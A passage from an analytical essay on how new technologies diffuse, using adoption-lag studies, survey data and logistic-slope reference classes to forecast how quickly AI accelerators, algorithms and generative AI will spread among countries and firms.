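*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Newer technologies generally arrived sooner, with large exceptions.

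| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Fink and colleagues' trend for all the technologies is

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

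which means the lag shrinks by about two-thirds per century. If we date generative AI from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the formula gives a lag of about 8 years. Their separate trend for technologies invented before 1990 gives 11 years, while the one for technologies invented since then gives 1.6 years. The short estimate rests on just three technologies, all of them generations of mobile networks.

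The 4G lag is also short partly because Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within range of a 4G network, whether or not they used it. For solar power they counted the electricity generated, and for electric cars the vehicles on the road, both of which are much stricter measures of adoption.

The starting date can matter just as much. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, 37 years before average adoption in 2010. Starting in 2008, when Tesla began delivering its first car, would cut the lag to two years.

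The strongest evidence for regularity concerns the general shape of the curves. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) examined 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that one common curve fits well after allowing each country its own starting date and level of use. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the curve is not logistic once it includes how intensively people use a technology. It also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about which countries will adopt AI early than about how many years the others will take.

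### Chips and algorithms have different precedents

The second premise is that AI resembles the technologies in these histories. Accelerators and algorithms differ from each other in most of the features that affected how fast those technologies spread.

| Feature | Hybrid corn | Factory electricity | AI accelerators | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers or users | Many farmers | Many factories | A few companies own most of them | Any developer who knows the method |
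| Other investment needed | Little | New factory layouts, power lines | Data centers, networks, power supply | Little for developers, often more for users |
| Ease of copying | Hard without the parent strains | Moderate | Very hard | Easy once someone publishes the method |
| Time between generations | A few years | Decades | One to two years | Often months |
| Dependence on power and factories | Low | High | High | Low, except for large experiments |

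Like factory electricity, accelerators need expensive infrastructure. But hydroelectric plants mainly helped factories within 30 kilometers, whereas a data center can serve customers on another continent.

Old equipment also slows the spread of new accelerators much less than it slowed the spread of electric motors, because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. If a fixed number of factories each last 40 years and are replaced only when they wear out, only a quarter have been replaced after ten years. AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up at least 62% of capacity, even if nobody scraps an old one.

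The small number of buyers makes the comparison less reliable, because a few cloud companies can raise or cut their orders together, whereas thousands of factory owners decided independently.

Algorithms are more like hybrid seed. A developer can test a new training method on a small model first, much as almost every farmer who adopted hybrids planted only part of the crop with them in the first year. Many methods are free to copy, and the best-known open-weight models have spread within months.

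Hybrid corn is also a less encouraging precedent for AI users. Griliches called it a method of inventing because breeders had to produce a separate variety for each region. A language model works everywhere, but a developer elsewhere cannot connect it in advance to one hospital's records and rules. An algorithm can therefore reach every developer quickly and still take years to change how most hospitals operate.

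### AI use compared with computers and the internet

Early adoption of generative AI was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that nearly 40% had used generative AI (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three.

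By late 2024 the share had reached 45%, according to the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Among employed people, 27% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. The journal version concludes that generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer did, while an earlier version found that it spread only as fast.

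The comparison measures each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product, which for personal computers was the IBM PC of 1981. If it started with the Apple II, which went on sale in 1977, computers would have taken seven years to reach 20% adoption. The choice of starting product changes the size of generative AI's lead but does not eliminate it.

A more serious problem is that buying a computer and trying a chatbot are different kinds of adoption. The basic IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone or computer could try ChatGPT for free. Generative AI also benefited from computers and internet connections that had taken decades to reach most homes. A fairer comparison for a chatbot would be an earlier free online service, such as a search engine or social network.

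The number of users is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. In May 2026, 62% of Americans surveyed used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly 90% of those users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 16% of everyone surveyed. One survey of use at work found a decline, while two others found increases toward 50%.

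The number of users is an even worse guide to demand for chips. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees each use one unit of computing a day for chatbot questions. If 20 of them switch to AI agents that use 200 units a day each, daily use rises from 600 units to 4,580, while the share of employees using AI stays at 60%. None of them owns an accelerator before or after. The computer surveys of the 1980s tracked hardware much more closely, because each new home user usually meant another machine.

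### Does AI have to wait for organizations to change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits, and a better model speeds up only some of the stages. A hospital, for example, still has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also object to the comparison with personal computers because it ignores how much people use AI and how expensive computers were.

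In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. That gap would help explain why software developers, who can run tests on a program, adopted agents sooner than people in professions whose work takes longer to check.

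The history of the electric motor supports the view that adoption lags behind the technology, because electric motors worked long before most factories got the full benefit from them. Census surveys also support it, since the share of American firms using AI has grown much more slowly than the supply of compute.

Critics think AI may be too different for such precedents to apply. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The best argument for faster adoption is that AI reaches users through existing networks and devices and can do some of the work of adoption itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's databases, convert old files and answer employees' questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. New companies can also organize their work around AI from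 the start, just as the owners of new factories in the 1920s could choose unit drive.

How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends largely on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose a company needs 24 months to adopt an AI system: 8 for software, 6 for training staff, and 10 for approvals and reorganization. If AI makes the software work and training four times as fast, the total falls to 13.5 months. If AI did both instantly, the company would still need 10 months. It could go faster only if its managers approved changes with less review or if AI made the review much quicker.

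Researchers could test whether AI is speeding up its own adoption by recording how long companies take to go from buying an AI system to using it routinely. If it is, that time should fall with each generation of models, and most steeply for software and training. Existing surveys mostly record whether people and firms use AI, although *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure how workers use it in their jobs.

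The faster view has been right about first use, since tens of millions of Americans tried chatbots within two years. The record so far fits the slower view better on routine use in business. But much of that record predates AI agents that can reliably do a day's work, so it is weak evidence about how quickly firms will adopt them.

### Technologies missing from the record

Histories of diffusion mostly describe technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and kept only the 57% of estimates that were plausible and precise. Farmer and Lafond's tests of cost trends had a similar weakness, because they left out technologies that had not become cheaper.

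Studying only technologies that succeeded, such as cars, telephones and the internet, makes diffusion look more certain than it is. It leaves out cases like Lisp machines, the specialized AI computers that several companies sold in the 1980s. These machines ran the programming language that most AI researchers then used, but their market collapsed around 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up.

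Suppose 70% of chip designs that eventually succeed reach half of their potential buyers within five years. If a new design has a 60% chance of succeeding, its chance of reaching half of its potential buyers in that time is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

A different kind of selection can make recent technologies seem to be adopted faster than older ones. Suppose adoption lags have never changed and are equally likely to be 5, 15, 25, 35 or 45 years. Among technologies invented 50 years ago, researchers can observe every lag, and the average is 25 years. Among those invented 20 years ago, they can observe only the lags of 5 and 15 years, so the average appears to be 10 years because the slower technologies aren't in the data yet.

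This problem most affects the trend for inventions since 1990, because a technology from 2001 that needed 40 years to spread could not yet be in the data. It cannot explain the whole decline, though. Fink and colleagues found average lags of 66 years for a steelmaking process invented in 1855, 48 years for one from 1907 and 14 years for one from 1950, and all three processes have had plenty of time to spread.

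Selection bias matters less when forecasting the spread of generative AI as a whole, which most Americans already use, than when forecasting the spread of a newly released chip or algorithm. Most new training methods never become standard, and developers rarely publish the ones that failed.

### From past cases to a forecast

Earlier technologies are still useful as a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes give a starting range. A forecaster estimating the share of American firms that use AI can convert each case to a logistic slope. With a ceiling of 100%, the slope is the yearly change in ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share that has adopted the technology.

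| Case | Slope per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.02 | 4 |
| Hybrid corn in Alabama | 0.51 | 9 |
| AI use by American firms, 2025–26 | 0.48 | 9 |
| North Carolina textile producers using electricity, 1905–26 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Electricity's share of American factory power, 1900–1930 | 0.12 | 37 |

The bottom three slopes are rough because they use only the first and last values. Still, they suggest that AI has been spreading among American firms about as fast as hybrid corn did in Alabama, and roughly twice as fast as electricity did among textile producers.

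The two electricity rows also measure different things. A mill counted as electrified if it used any electricity, just as a firm counts as an AI user if it uses AI in any business function. Electricity's share of total factory power, which rose only about half as fast, is more comparable to the share of work done with AI. North Carolina's power use followed a similar trend to the country's, so location probably explains little of the difference. Forecasts of how much work AI will do should therefore start with a slower rate than forecasts of how many firms will use it.

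From 24.6% in October 2026, the share of firms using AI would rise to 38% in three years at the mill slope and 87% at the Iowa slope. At AI's own recent slope it would reach 58%, or 48% if we refit the recent data assuming that only 60% of firms will ever find AI worthwhile. This range is wide, but it is a better starting point than the one precedent that seems most like AI.

The forecaster should next adjust for relevant differences without counting any of them twice. AI's recent slope already includes the benefits of existing networks, free chatbots and easy software updates, so the forecaster should not raise it again for those reasons. Agents would justify raising it if they take over more of the work of adoption and speed up adoption by more than they did in 2026. Stricter rules or a long shortage of compute would justify lowering it.

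Forecasts of hardware need different precedents. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how long a typical country will take to adopt modern accelerators in its own data centers. In Fink and colleagues' data, the average lag was 14 years for both cellphones and personal computers, 23 for wind power and 37 for electric cars. But some of those lags include years when the technology was too expensive for most buyers, whereas many owners of accelerators already earn back what they paid. The forecaster might therefore halve the range, then add a quarter for export controls and chip shortages. This gives 9 to 23 years from the H100's release in 2022, or between 2031 and 2045. Both adjustments are guesses, but stating them separately lets someone who disagrees with one change it and keep the rest of the forecast.
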